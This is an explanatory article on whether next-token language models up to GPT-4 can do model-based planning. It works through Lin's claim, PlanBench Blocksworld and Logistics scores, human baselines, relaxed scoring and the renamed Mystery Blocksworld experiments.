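# Can next-token language models up to GPT-4 plan several steps ahead? What the benchmarks show

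## What does the claim say, and what is model-based planning?

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Programs have done this for more than half a century by using a formal description of the problem to search through possible sequences. Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, instead learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, without a built-in planner. They can write a plan for a wedding, a delivery route or stacking blocks, but researchers disagree about whether the process that produces the text counts as planning.

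In her 2025 post *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?*, Jennifer Lin gave a mostly negative answer for models up to GPT-4. The post summarises a report of about 40 pages, which Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) funded with a $70,000 grant. Lin works at Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. She previously worked in theoretical physics and then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

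### Lin's conclusion and its hedges

Lin thinks "pure" LLMs up to GPT-4 probably cannot do model-based planning for a nontrivial number of steps, even when the states of the world are very simple. Model-based planning means, roughly, choosing actions by working out where they would lead.

The hedges carry a good deal of the meaning. "Probably" marks a judgment from test results, which is weaker than a proof that such models could never plan. Lin in fact thinks that larger systems built on language models could plausibly do model-based planning in an inefficient way, perhaps by writing out each intermediate state as text. (A reader replied by asking whether people do any better in their heads, or whether they too lean on tools that amount to the same inefficient method.)

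The claim gives no figure for "a nontrivial number" of actions. A model that can work out the result of one or two actions doesn't refute it, so the relevant evidence is how performance changes as problems get longer. Without a figure, a defender of the claim could raise the threshold each time a model clears it. "Very simple states" makes the claim bolder, because the claimed failure then extends to toy worlds with a handful of objects, where the messiness of real life can't excuse it.

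Lin rests the conclusion mostly on existing benchmarks, standard sets of test problems that other researchers had already given to the models. In one well-known set, from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 found valid plans for about a third of the block-stacking problems. Lin warns that existing benchmarks may measure model-based planning imperfectly, and she sketches a new one. Her worry makes sense because a benchmark score depends only on what the model writes, while she wanted a definition that researchers could in principle compare with the patterns of information processing inside a trained model.

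Lin makes a separate claim about reasoning models up to o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. She says they probably can't do model-based planning for a nontrivial number of steps either, but she calls the results preliminary and refers to "relatively simple" states, where her earlier claim said "very simple". The change in wording seems to leave open the possibility that o1 can plan this way when the states are very simple.

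Lin says her report is still rough in places and doesn't fully define two of its concepts, "efficient planning" and "sufficiently convoluted" tasks. Her posted summary gives the findings but not the definition of model-based planning they rest on. The definitions here therefore come from the general literature on planning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and hers may differ in detail.

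### Why planning matters to the dispute over scaling

GPT-4 sharpened an existing disagreement about how capable language models could become. Ajeya Cotra (2023), announcing the funding programme that awarded Lin's grant, wrote that some experts predicted AI systems would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought people had overstated what LLMs can do and expected the technology to have a modest impact before it ran into fundamental limitations. Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems built from LLMs* stated that experts had no consensus on what such systems would be capable of even in the next few years.

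Lin calls planning a frequent crux in the debate over whether LLM-based models are on track to scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Suppose that some consequential tasks require a system to work out the results of a series of actions in a situation nobody has written about. If training on text never produces this ability, more text and bigger models will add to the stock of remembered solutions but leave those tasks out of reach. If the ability does emerge with scale, a main reason to expect a limit disappears. Lin claims only that model-based planning *may* be necessary for certain consequential tasks, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt even that, since much competent human work relies on habit and precedent.

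People disagree partly because, as Lin points out, they use "world-model" to mean different things. In earlier research, Lin helped reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found evidence that it computes the state of the board from the moves so far. Some would call that a world-model. But planning requires working out what the board would look like, say, three moves later, and a network can track the current board without doing that. From here on, "world-model" means whatever lets a system predict the state that results from taking a given action in a given state.

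### What makes a language model "pure"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. The model writes a plan of six actions the same way, and the process doesn't require it to choose the sixth action before writing the first.

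GPT-4 is only approximately a "pure" LLM. After training it on text, OpenAI tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compared or rated its answers and further training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. Here, a pure LLM may have had this kind of tuning, but it was not trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model such as o1 was, and it writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. For this reason, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, an evaluation of o1, treats it as a new kind of model, and cites OpenAI's claim to have built it to escape the normal limitations of LLMs.

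A pure LLM can also write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad if the prompt asks for them. The claim about GPT-4 applies whether the model uses a scratchpad or answers directly.

### States, actions and valid plans

Classical planning is the simplest kind of planning problem, with no chance events and no hidden information. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore chose it as the most fundamental case to test. A *state* is a full description of the facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A *goal* is a set of facts that should hold at the end; it need not fix every detail of the final state. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when its turn comes. Researchers usually write all this in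 the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that planning programs can read.

In symbols, let *s* be the set of facts that are true now, and let pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*) be the preconditions of action *a*, the facts that it makes true and the facts that it makes false. If pre(*a*) is contained in *s*, the next state is

T(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

T is the *transition function*, the simplest form of a world-model. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If *s* lacks one of the action's preconditions, the action is impossible and T is undefined for that pair.

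Model-based planning combines this function with a goal test, which checks whether a state contains all the facts in the goal, and a way of comparing candidate sequences of actions. The system applies T to the present state and a possible action, then applies T to the result and the next action, until it has found where the sequence would lead. It does this for more than one sequence and chooses among them by their outcomes. It doesn't need to try every sequence, and good planners skip most of them. T can be learned instead of supplied in advance. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* cites MuZero and Dreamer, two systems that learned their world-models from experience and did very well on complex tasks.

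Model-based planning requires both an accurate transition function and a comparison of alternatives. Without the comparison, a system with a perfect transition function is only a simulator. If the transition function is faulty, the system will choose among outcomes that would not occur, however many alternatives it compares.

### A worked example in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a toy domain that planning researchers have used for decades. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and the tops of other blocks. A block is *clear* if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can take four actions.

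| Action | Preconditions | Facts made true | Facts made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | the hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X; Y is clear |
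| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |

One example problem has three blocks, A, B and C. C starts on top of A, and A and B start on the table. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. The shortest valid plan has six actions.

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
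| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table, both clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table, all clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table, both clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C; A and C are on the table; A and B are clear; the hand is empty |
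| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is on C and clear; C is on the table |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B, B is on C, C is on the table; A is clear; the hand is empty |

The puzzle is small, but the obvious shortcut of achieving the parts of the goal one after the other fails. Suppose we start with "A on B". C is in the way, so we unstack it, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. After four actions, half the goal holds. But with A on top, B is not clear and the hand cannot pick it up. To get B onto C, we have to take A off again, which undoes the half already achieved, and the whole job then takes ten actions.

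Starting with "B on C" also takes ten actions, although it looks more promising because B and C are both clear at the outset. Two actions put B on C, but C is still on A, so the resulting tower of three has to be dismantled to free A. The short plan starts by putting C on the table, which achieves neither part of the goal and becomes useful only several steps later.

A model-based planner can find that out by simulation. From the starting state there are 142 executable sequences of six actions, including those that undo earlier actions, and exactly one reaches the goal. A planner that applied the transition function to all of them would find it. It would need far less work if it recorded the states it had already reached, because three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states.

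These figures separate the two quantities that Lin's claim depends on. The first is the number of steps, which determines how many futures there are to compare. With the same three blocks, the 142 sequences of six actions grow to 786 sequences of eight and 4,366 of ten. The second is the complexity of the state, which determines how much a planner must track to predict each step correctly. In Blocksworld, that is very little. The state of three blocks can be described with sixteen true-or-false facts and fits into one English sentence. Even the largest Blocksworld problems that Valmeekam and colleagues generated, with five blocks, have only 866 possible states.

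Lin suspects that the real bottleneck for LLM-based models may be the complexity of the state, and in particular whether it can be described compactly in tokens. Blocksworld states are easy to describe this way, unlike the state of a building site or of a company in the middle of a negotiation, so failures in Blocksworld are harder to blame on the difficulty of describing the world.

### Three ways to produce a correct plan

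The six lines of the plan above could come from a system that never compared any futures at all.

The model might be recalling the solution. Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly, and textbooks have explained how to solve it for decades. A model trained on enough text might continue a description of the puzzle with the right six actions, much as it would complete a proverb. It can also adapt a plan for a similar problem by swapping the names of the blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues think LLMs are powerful mainly because they find patterns of this sort, not because they simulate a world from first principles.

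They also explain why recall can look so much like planning. Making a plan requires knowing which actions exist and what they do, and then putting them in an order in which no action spoils the work of another. Text from the web is an excellent source of knowledge about actions. For a wedding plan or a recipe, that knowledge is often enough, because the ordering is easy or the person judging the plan is forgiving. In Blocksworld, the prompt lists the actions and a program checks the result, so the only difficulty is getting the order right.

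Another possibility is a fixed rule, a procedure that picks the next action from the present state and the goal without examining alternative futures. A very good rule for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build upwards, leaving in place any block that is already in its goal position if all the blocks beneath it are too. In the example, C is the only block standing on another, so the rule takes it off and puts it on the table. The lowest pair in the goal is B on C, so the rule picks up B and stacks it on C, then picks up A and stacks it on B. The rule produces the same six actions in the same order without predicting or comparing any futures.

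The rule solves any Blocksworld problem that has a solution, with any number of blocks, using at most four actions per block. The resulting plan may not be the shortest, however. Finding the shortest plan is much harder in general. It is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The remaining possibility is model-based planning, which differs from the others most clearly when the world changes. Suppose the table has room for only two blocks. The remembered solution and the fixed rule both fail at the second action, because there is no longer room to put C down on the table. A model-based planner needs only the updated precondition for that action. It can then search from the same start, find that it can reach only four arrangements of the blocks, none of which is the goal, and correctly conclude that no plan exists.

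Real systems may well mix these methods, for instance by recalling most of a plan and simulating only the difficult part, and it is often hard to tell from a finished plan which method produced it. One GPT-4 plan that Valmeekam and colleagues print does give a hint. A red block stood on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. Four actions are enough, which are to take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 used six, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table before moving orange. The plan is valid, and it is exactly what the rule "put everything on the table, then build upwards" would produce. A planner that had compared the two sequences would have had no reason to move the red block, but one that stopped at the first valid plan it found might also have moved it.

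## How often does GPT-4 find a valid plan on PlanBench?

GPT-4 solved about a third of the small Blocksworld problems and about a tenth of the Logistics problems in a 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, who presented the problems in several formats and used a program to check the plans. The study also includes a much lower average, a test on people and a more forgiving way of scoring, all of which affect how to interpret these figures.

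### How the test works

The problems belong to a larger benchmark. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, assembled about 26,250 prompts that test planning and related skills.

For Blocksworld, the researchers produced 600 problems with three to five blocks, using a problem generator from the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. Most have a shortest plan of eight actions or fewer. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, took 0.149 seconds on average to find an optimal plan. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used the PlanBench framework to generate problems with up to 12 blocks.

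In Logistics, trucks carry packages between places in the same city, and airplanes carry them between cities. Each city has one truck and one airport. The study used 200 of these problems, and their plans tend to be longer. LPG, a planning program that starts from a flawed or empty plan and repairs it, produced plans that averaged 23.7 actions in Logistics and 8.45 in Blocksworld when it started from an empty plan. (LPG doesn't look for the shortest plan, so these averages overstate how many actions the problems need.)

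The test of GPT-4 on each problem went as follows.

1. The prompt listed the possible actions and their rules.
2. In the one-shot version, the prompt then gave one solved example. The zero-shot version left it out.
3. The prompt described the starting state and the goal of a new problem, and GPT-4 wrote a plan.
4. A program extracted the actions from the answer and, if they were in English, translated them into PDDL.
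5. VAL, a program that checks plans, determined whether the plan was valid.

Any valid plan counted, however long, and a plan with even one impossible action scored nothing. If the program couldn't extract a plan from an answer, the researchers marked the answer wrong. They ran both versions in English and in PDDL, once per problem, between March and May 2023. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token.

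### GPT-4's scores and those of earlier models

The table shows how many valid plans GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, produced for problems with ordinary names. The percentages are recalculated from the counts because some of the study's own are slightly off. For example, the study lists 210 out of 600 as 34.6%, but it is 35.0%.

| Domain | Format | Solved example in prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
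|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | English | One | 206/600 (34.3%) | 37/600 (6.2%) |
| Blocksworld | English | None | 210/600 (35.0%) | 8/600 (1.3%) |
| Blocksworld | PDDL | One | 75/600 (12.5%) | 12/600 (2.0%) |
| Blocksworld | PDDL | None | 106/600 (17.7%) | 12/600 (2.0%) |
| Logistics | English | One | 28/200 (14.0%) | 1/200 (0.5%) |
| Logistics | English | None | 15/200 (7.5%) | 1/200 (0.5%) |
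| Logistics | PDDL | One | 28/200 (14.0%) | 1/200 (0.5%) |
| Logistics | PDDL | None | 11/200 (5.5%) | 0/200 (0%) |

The difference between 206 and 210 is too small to mean anything, since with 600 problems each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But GPT-4 can't have solved a third of the problems by guessing. In the earlier three-block example, only one of the 142 executable sequences of six actions led to the goal.

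Older models may have solved some problems by copying the example in the prompt. In the February 2023 version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues printed GPT-3's answer to the problem of getting the orange block onto the red one. GPT-3 found the shortest plan, with four actions, where GPT-4 later used six. But the example plan also consisted of unstacking a block, putting it down, picking up another and stacking it, in that order, so GPT-3 only had to change the colours. When the researchers took problems that an instruction-tuned GPT-3 had solved and put a different example in the prompt, its accuracy dropped sharply. GPT-4's Blocksworld score doesn't seem to depend on this kind of copying, because it did just as well with no example.

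In Logistics the example did matter, and two of the printed answers suggest how. Both examples began by flying an empty airplane to fetch a package. In one of the new problems, the airplane and the package were already in the same place. GPT-4 adapted the example correctly, leaving out the first flight and simply loading the package, flying it to its destination and unloading it. In the other, an airplane and two packages were in the same place, but GPT-4 followed the example too closely, flying the empty airplane away and then trying to load packages it had left behind.

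The PDDL scores are harder to interpret. Blocksworld has the same states and actions in either notation, so a planner that had read the rules correctly would do equally well in both. With an example, GPT-4 solved 206 problems in English but only 75 in PDDL. Without one, it solved 210 in English and 106 in PDDL. An inability to read PDDL can't explain the gap, because the format made little difference in Logistics.

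Some of the failures in English may also have come from misreading the prompt. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that language models often got the starting state wrong when given PlanBench's original Blocksworld prompt. In its experiments, the model therefore restated the starting state in a short form, such as "yellow on red; blue; orange", before planning. A model that starts from the wrong state will usually fail however well it plans, so the original scores may understate GPT-4's ability to plan. But a system that can't keep track of a few facts about four blocks lacks something that model-based planning needs.

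The older models did far worse. With the one-shot English prompt, the original GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 Blocksworld problems and its instruction-tuned successor solved 41. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 solved 54. BLOOM, an open model, solved 4 of the 250 problems it attempted.

Valmeekam and colleagues write that the choice of model doesn't seem to have a major effect on the poor results. That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 1% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that by September 2024 another pure LLM, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6% on the same set of problems, though such models still did poorly when the researchers renamed the actions.

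### What does the 12% average cover?

In their abstract, Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 had an average success rate of about 12% "across the domains". It did better on Blocksworld problems written in English, solving about one in three.

The average is so low because it includes versions of Blocksworld with misleading or random names, which GPT-4 rarely solved. The study doesn't give a formula for the average, but the counts allow a reconstruction. GPT-4 has eight success rates for English prompts with and without an example, including four for renamed problems. The average of all eight is 12.2%. Averaging all sixteen of GPT-4's plan-generation results, including those for PDDL and chain of thought, also gives 12.2%.

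Without the renamed problems, the average for the English prompts is 22.7%. The separate scores for Blocksworld and Logistics are more useful, because the average still hides a large difference between them and gives the 200 Logistics problems as much weight as the 600 Blocksworld ones.

### Does training on Blocksworld help?

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the models did badly only because they had seen too few similar problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained it further on a particular kind of task. They used 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, none from the test set, and set aside a fifth for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems (20.3%), whereas the original GPT-3 had solved 6 with an example in the prompt. An earlier run, reported in the February version, gave a similar result of 82 out of 500.

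The researchers conclude that fine-tuning has a limited impact. The final score is low, but an increase from 1% to 20% is large for only 800 training problems. The experiment is weak evidence about what GPT-4 could have learned, because it used the weakest of the GPT models in the study with OpenAI's default settings and didn't test whether more examples would have raised the score further.

The rule "put every block on the table, then build upwards" would have solved all 600 problems, but after 800 examples, GPT-3 still hadn't learned to apply that rule, or any other method, reliably. A model can pass this test without planning, so when GPT-4 fails, it lacks both a working planner and a good rule, or at least hasn't used them.

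### What happens under more forgiving scoring?

VAL gives a nearly correct plan a score of zero, the same as nonsense. To find out how bad GPT-4's failed plans were, Valmeekam and colleagues rescored its Blocksworld plans under easier versions of the rules, called *relaxations*.

*Delete relaxation* stops actions from making any fact false, so a block remains clear after the hand puts another block on it, and the hand remains empty while it holds a block. *Precondition relaxation* lets the hand take any action at any time, with the usual effects. The most lenient version combines the two.

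In the earlier example, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose that a model writes this plan:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.

This plan has the same six actions as the shortest plan, but it puts A onto B too early. Under the normal rules, it fails at the fifth action because A is on top of B. It passes under delete relaxation, where B still counts as clear, and under precondition relaxation, where the hand can pick up B anyway.

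The most lenient version is easy to state precisely. If *s*₀ is the starting state, *G* is the goal and the plan consists of the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the plan passes when

*G* ⊆ *s*₀ ∪ add(*a*₁) ∪ … ∪ add(*a*ₙ).

Every part of the goal must either be true at the start or be made true by some action in the plan. The order of the actions doesn't matter, so in the example, a plan passes if it contains "stack A on B" and "stack B on C" anywhere.

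About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed even this test. Except for any answers the program couldn't read, these plans left out an action that the goal required. This is surprising because a model could usually pass by copying each part of the goal from the prompt and writing "stack" in front of it.

Averaged over the five kinds of prompt, 27% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were valid under the normal rules. About another 34% passed only the lenient test, because they included an action for every part of the goal but broke a rule or undid their own progress. We'd expect such failures from a model that can pick relevant actions but doesn't work out their consequences, and they fit Lin's claim well. The remaining 39% failed more crudely, missing even the lenient test. A plan can pass that test without looking ahead, so these failures don't show that GPT-4 could look ahead two steps but not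 six.

### How well do people do?

Valmeekam and colleagues also recruited 50 people through the paid-study platform Prolific and gave each of them a random problem from the Blocksworld set. Thirty-nine people (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest plan.

GPT-4 did much worse than people at finding the shortest plan. Valmeekam and colleagues report that when the prompt said each action takes a minute and asked for the quickest plan, GPT-4 found an optimal one for 198 of the 600 problems (33%). Of 50 people, 35 (70%) found an optimal plan.

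Fifty people is a small sample, and the true success rate for people like these could plausibly lie between 65% and 87%, but even 65% is far above GPT-4's 34%. In a second study, which supports the result, 39 of 49 other people succeeded without help from a language model. Another 48 people saw a plan from GPT-4 as a suggestion, and 33 of them succeeded. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

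The two scores measure slightly different things. GPT-4's is the share of problems that one model solved, and the human score is the share of people who solved the one problem they were given. The human score doesn't show whether a typical person would solve four problems out of five, or whether most people would solve nearly all of them and a few almost none.

All 21 people who failed without help wrote a plan that contained an impossible action. The researchers applied the lenient test only to plans from language models, so it is not known how many of these 21 plans would have passed it.

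The participants had some advantages. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail in the February version. Each person first studied an example with its solution and practised entering that plan. They then wrote a plan for the new problem in their own words and translated it by choosing actions from a list. The researchers checked the original wording by hand in case a participant had mistranslated it. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a valid plan and lost 50 cents for an invalid one.

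*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires researchers to report the time and resources that people in a human baseline had. It also warns that a baseline can be too low if researchers don't do enough to get good work from participants. The Blocksworld study gives an expected time of 25 to 35 minutes and describes the payments in full. The payments were small, so 78% may well understate what people can do when they try hard.

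The list of permitted aids was looser than in some recent work. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for instance, allowed its human participants pen and paper, calculators and translation software, and prohibited search engines and chatbots. The instructions for the Blocksworld study mention no prohibited tools. (The participants would have gained little by asking ChatGPT, given GPT-3.5's scores.)

### Did people plan in their heads?

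Probably not all of the participants planned entirely in their heads. Their instructions, included in the study's appendix, recommend having pen and paper at hand to help visualise the problem. The researchers don't report how many people followed this advice. Before submitting an answer, someone with a pen can draw the stacks, cross out a block and redraw it in its new place, and abandon a plan that doesn't work.

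GPT-4 had no equivalent of scratch paper under the standard prompts. The zero-shot prompt told it to give only the actions, and it had to commit to the first action before writing the second. The comparison of 78% with 34% is therefore between people who could use scratch paper and a model that could not. This gives some force to a reader's question to Lin about whether people working in their heads do any better than language models.

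The lack of scratch paper doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When prompted to write out the state before and after every action, GPT-4 solved 214 problems instead of 206. But GPT-4 was told to follow a single plan from start to finish, while a person with scratch paper can also try several plans and compare them. A fairer comparison would allow either both or neither to experiment.

Psychologists test whether people can plan in their heads with the Tower of London, a task closely related to Blocksworld. The task is to rearrange coloured balls or discs, one move at a time, until they match a target. In *The effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors on brain functional networks*, people saw the starting and target arrangements and worked out the smallest number of moves mentally. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour*, they had 20 seconds to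 give the number of moves and didn't have to make them.

Even in this test, people can look at pictures of the start and the goal, whereas PlanBench describes both in sentences. Psychologists also disagree about what a good score means. According to *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, some think the test measures high-level control of thought, while others think it measures lower-level procedures or the demands on working memory.

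The Blocksworld study had no group that worked without paper, so its results don't show how much of the 78% depended on paper. If people without paper did no better than GPT-4, GPT-4's low score would no longer be evidence that it can't do something people can do in their heads. Lin's claim would still hold, because it is about what GPT-4 can do, whether or not people do better.

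## What happens when the same problems get new names?

GPT-4's valid Blocksworld plans could have come from recalling similar text, from a fixed rule or from model-based planning. To help tell these apart, Valmeekam and colleagues created Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions and facts new names but keeps the underlying puzzle the same. A system that plans from the stated rules should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered text about blocks and tables should do worse.

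### How the renaming works

One version uses misleading English words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A block on the table is a "planet", a clear block is a "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". A block on top of another "craves" it. The other version uses random strings of letters and digits. The table shows the same action in all three vocabularies.

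| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up X | Attack X | 1jpkithdyjmlikck X |
| Preconditions | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | Province X; Planet X; Harmony | aqcjuuehivl8auwt X; 51nbwlachmfartjn X; 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Fact made true | The hand holds X | Pain X | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj X |
| Facts made false | All three preconditions | All three preconditions | All three preconditions |

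None of this matters to a classical planner, which uses names only to check whether two facts or objects are the same. Let *r* be a renaming that gives every action and every fact its own new name, and that also renames the facts in each action's preconditions and effects. Then, whenever action *a* is possible in state *s*,

T(*r*(*s*), *r*(*a*)) = *r*(T(*s*, *a*)).

Taking the renamed action in the renamed state gives the same result as taking the original action and renaming the outcome. This holds for every action in a plan, so a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is valid. After renaming, the three-block example still has 142 executable sequences of six actions, and exactly one of them still reaches the goal.

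Conventional planners perform as the equation predicts. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each of the three versions, with an average time of 0.265 seconds in all three. In the earlier study by Valmeekam and colleagues, the plan-repairing program LPG started from an empty plan and needed an average of 15.8 search steps whether the names were ordinary or misleading.

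Valmeekam and colleagues credit the idea of disguising domains to Drew McDermott, who introduced it into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were domain-independent. A program with special tricks for Blocksworld would have lost its advantage on the disguised version because it could no longer recognise the domain.

### How far did GPT-4's scores fall?

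The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved under each set of names. The researchers didn't try random names in PDDL.

| Format | Solved example in prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | One | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| English | None | 210 (35.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 (0%) |
| PDDL | One | 75 (12.5%) | 17 (2.8%) | – |
| PDDL | None | 106 (17.7%) | 3 (0.5%) | – |

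The solved example made a difference once the names were misleading. When the problems were written in English, GPT-4 solved 26 with the example and only one without it. The answers that Valmeekam and colleagues print suggest that GPT-4 used the example as a template.

One of them is for a problem that GPT-4 had solved under its ordinary names. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The example plan in the misleading version was feast, succumb, attack, overcome. The correct plan for the new problem has the same actions in the same order, so GPT-4 only had to choose the right objects. Its answer began with those four actions, but in Blocksworld terms it took red off blue, put red down, and then tried to pick up yellow from the table, although yellow was on orange. With random names, GPT-4 again copied the order of the actions and failed at the same step.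 Without an example, it failed sooner, at the second action, by trying to pick up a block it was already holding.

GPT-4's failed plans might still have been close to correct. To see how useful its plans were as drafts, the researchers gave them to LPG to repair. With ordinary names, starting from GPT-4's plan cut LPG's search from 15.8 steps to 8.9. With misleading names, LPG needed 16.1 steps, slightly more than when it started from nothing. (A random plan of the same length was worse still, at 20.5 steps.)

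### The argument from renaming

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that whatever planning success the models had was probably due to pattern matching rather than reasoning, which "should be robust to name change". Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Planning depends only on the structure of a problem, meaning which actions are possible in each state and where they lead.
2. Renaming preserves that structure.
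3. A system that solves the ordinary problems by planning should therefore solve about as many of the renamed ones.
4. GPT-4 solved far fewer of the renamed ones.
5. So GPT-4's successes on the ordinary problems came from pattern matching.

The equation above proves that renaming preserves structure, but the English prompts also changed in another way. The ordinary rules are sentences about what "I can only" do, while the renamed rules list the facts that "need to be true" before each action and the facts that become true or false afterwards. This change probably didn't cause the collapse, since GPT-4's score also fell from 106 to 3 in PDDL, where the rules have the same form under either set of names. If anything, the renamed English rules are easier to apply mechanically, because they list every effect. The ordinary rules leave the reader to infer some effects, such as that a block becomes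 clear when the hand removes the block above it.

The weaker step in the argument is the inference that, because planning depends only on structure, a planner should do equally well under any names. A planning program receives the structure directly, but a language model first has to extract it from text, and GPT-4 may have failed at that extraction. Words such as "attack" and "harmony" have associations unrelated to the puzzle, which could make it hard to follow the stated rules even for a system that plans well once it understands them.

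The random names partly answer this objection, because they have no misleading associations and GPT-4 did no better with them. However, each is a 16-character string that a language model has to process in several pieces and then copy exactly into its answer. Short, meaningless names would be a fairer test than either the misleading names or the long random ones.

A comparison with people would also help, but the participants in the study saw only the ordinary problems. With pen and paper, people could probably work through the rules for "attack" and "feast", or notice that the puzzle is about stacking, but many might give up or make mistakes. If their success rate fell from 78% to 20%, we wouldn't conclude that they had solved the ordinary problems without planning. Without that measurement, we don't know how large a drop to expect from a system that can plan.

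### Does it help to translate the names back?

The translation experiment in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* tests whether unfamiliar words were the obstacle. The researchers gave GPT-4 the problems with misleading names and added a full key to the prompt. In the key, for example, "harmony" was a codeword for an empty hand, and "attack object a" meant picking up block A from the table. The key also included an instruction to think of the objects as blocks being stacked in towers with one hand.

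The researchers reasoned that language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and that GPT-4 was much better at ordinary Blocksworld. If it could combine the two skills, the key should have closed most of the gap. GPT-4 reached only 10%. (That is about the same as the 9% it scored without a key when it wrote out every intermediate state.)

This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 merely didn't know what the words meant. If it had translated each problem, solved the usual 35% and translated the plans back, it would have had to ruin about seven in ten of its correct plans through translation errors to score only 10%. That seems like a lot for a key with nine short entries.

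But we can't be sure that GPT-4 translated the problems. The prompt suggested that translating "may" be helpful and required the final answer in the misleading vocabulary, so GPT-4 would have had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the plan back within a single answer. A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 translate the problem, give the translation to a fresh copy of GPT-4, and use a program to convert the resulting plan back. If the translations were accurate, the fresh copy would be working on ordinary Blocksworld problems and would presumably solve about a third of them. That result would mean that GPT-4 can translate and plan but can't reliably combine the two without help.

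### Could a model plan only in familiar words?

GPT-4 may be able to plan with familiar names even if it can't with unfamiliar ones. A person who can do long division with ordinary digits might not manage it with ten invented symbols in their place, but that wouldn't mean the person had memorised the answers to all the ordinary sums. GPT-4 could similarly have a world-model of stacked blocks that it uses only when the problem mentions blocks, tables and hands.

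The translation experiment makes this less plausible, because the key mentioned blocks, a table and a hand, and GPT-4 still failed nine times out of ten. But the experiment doesn't rule it out, because the rules, starting state and goal were still written in the misleading vocabulary.

Even a world-model tied to familiar words would make Lin's claim false if GPT-4 used it to compare sequences of several actions. The renaming results are therefore better evidence that GPT-4 lacks a *general* ability to plan from stated rules than that it never plans in ordinary Blocksworld.

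Even if GPT-4 seems unlikely to be planning, it may not be pattern matching either. It might be following a fixed rule that it learned in terms of blocks and tables, such as "put every block on the table, then build upwards". Such a rule would fail under new names just as recall would. Solving every renamed problem wouldn't prove that a model plans, because it might have worked out the same rule in the new vocabulary without comparing possible futures.

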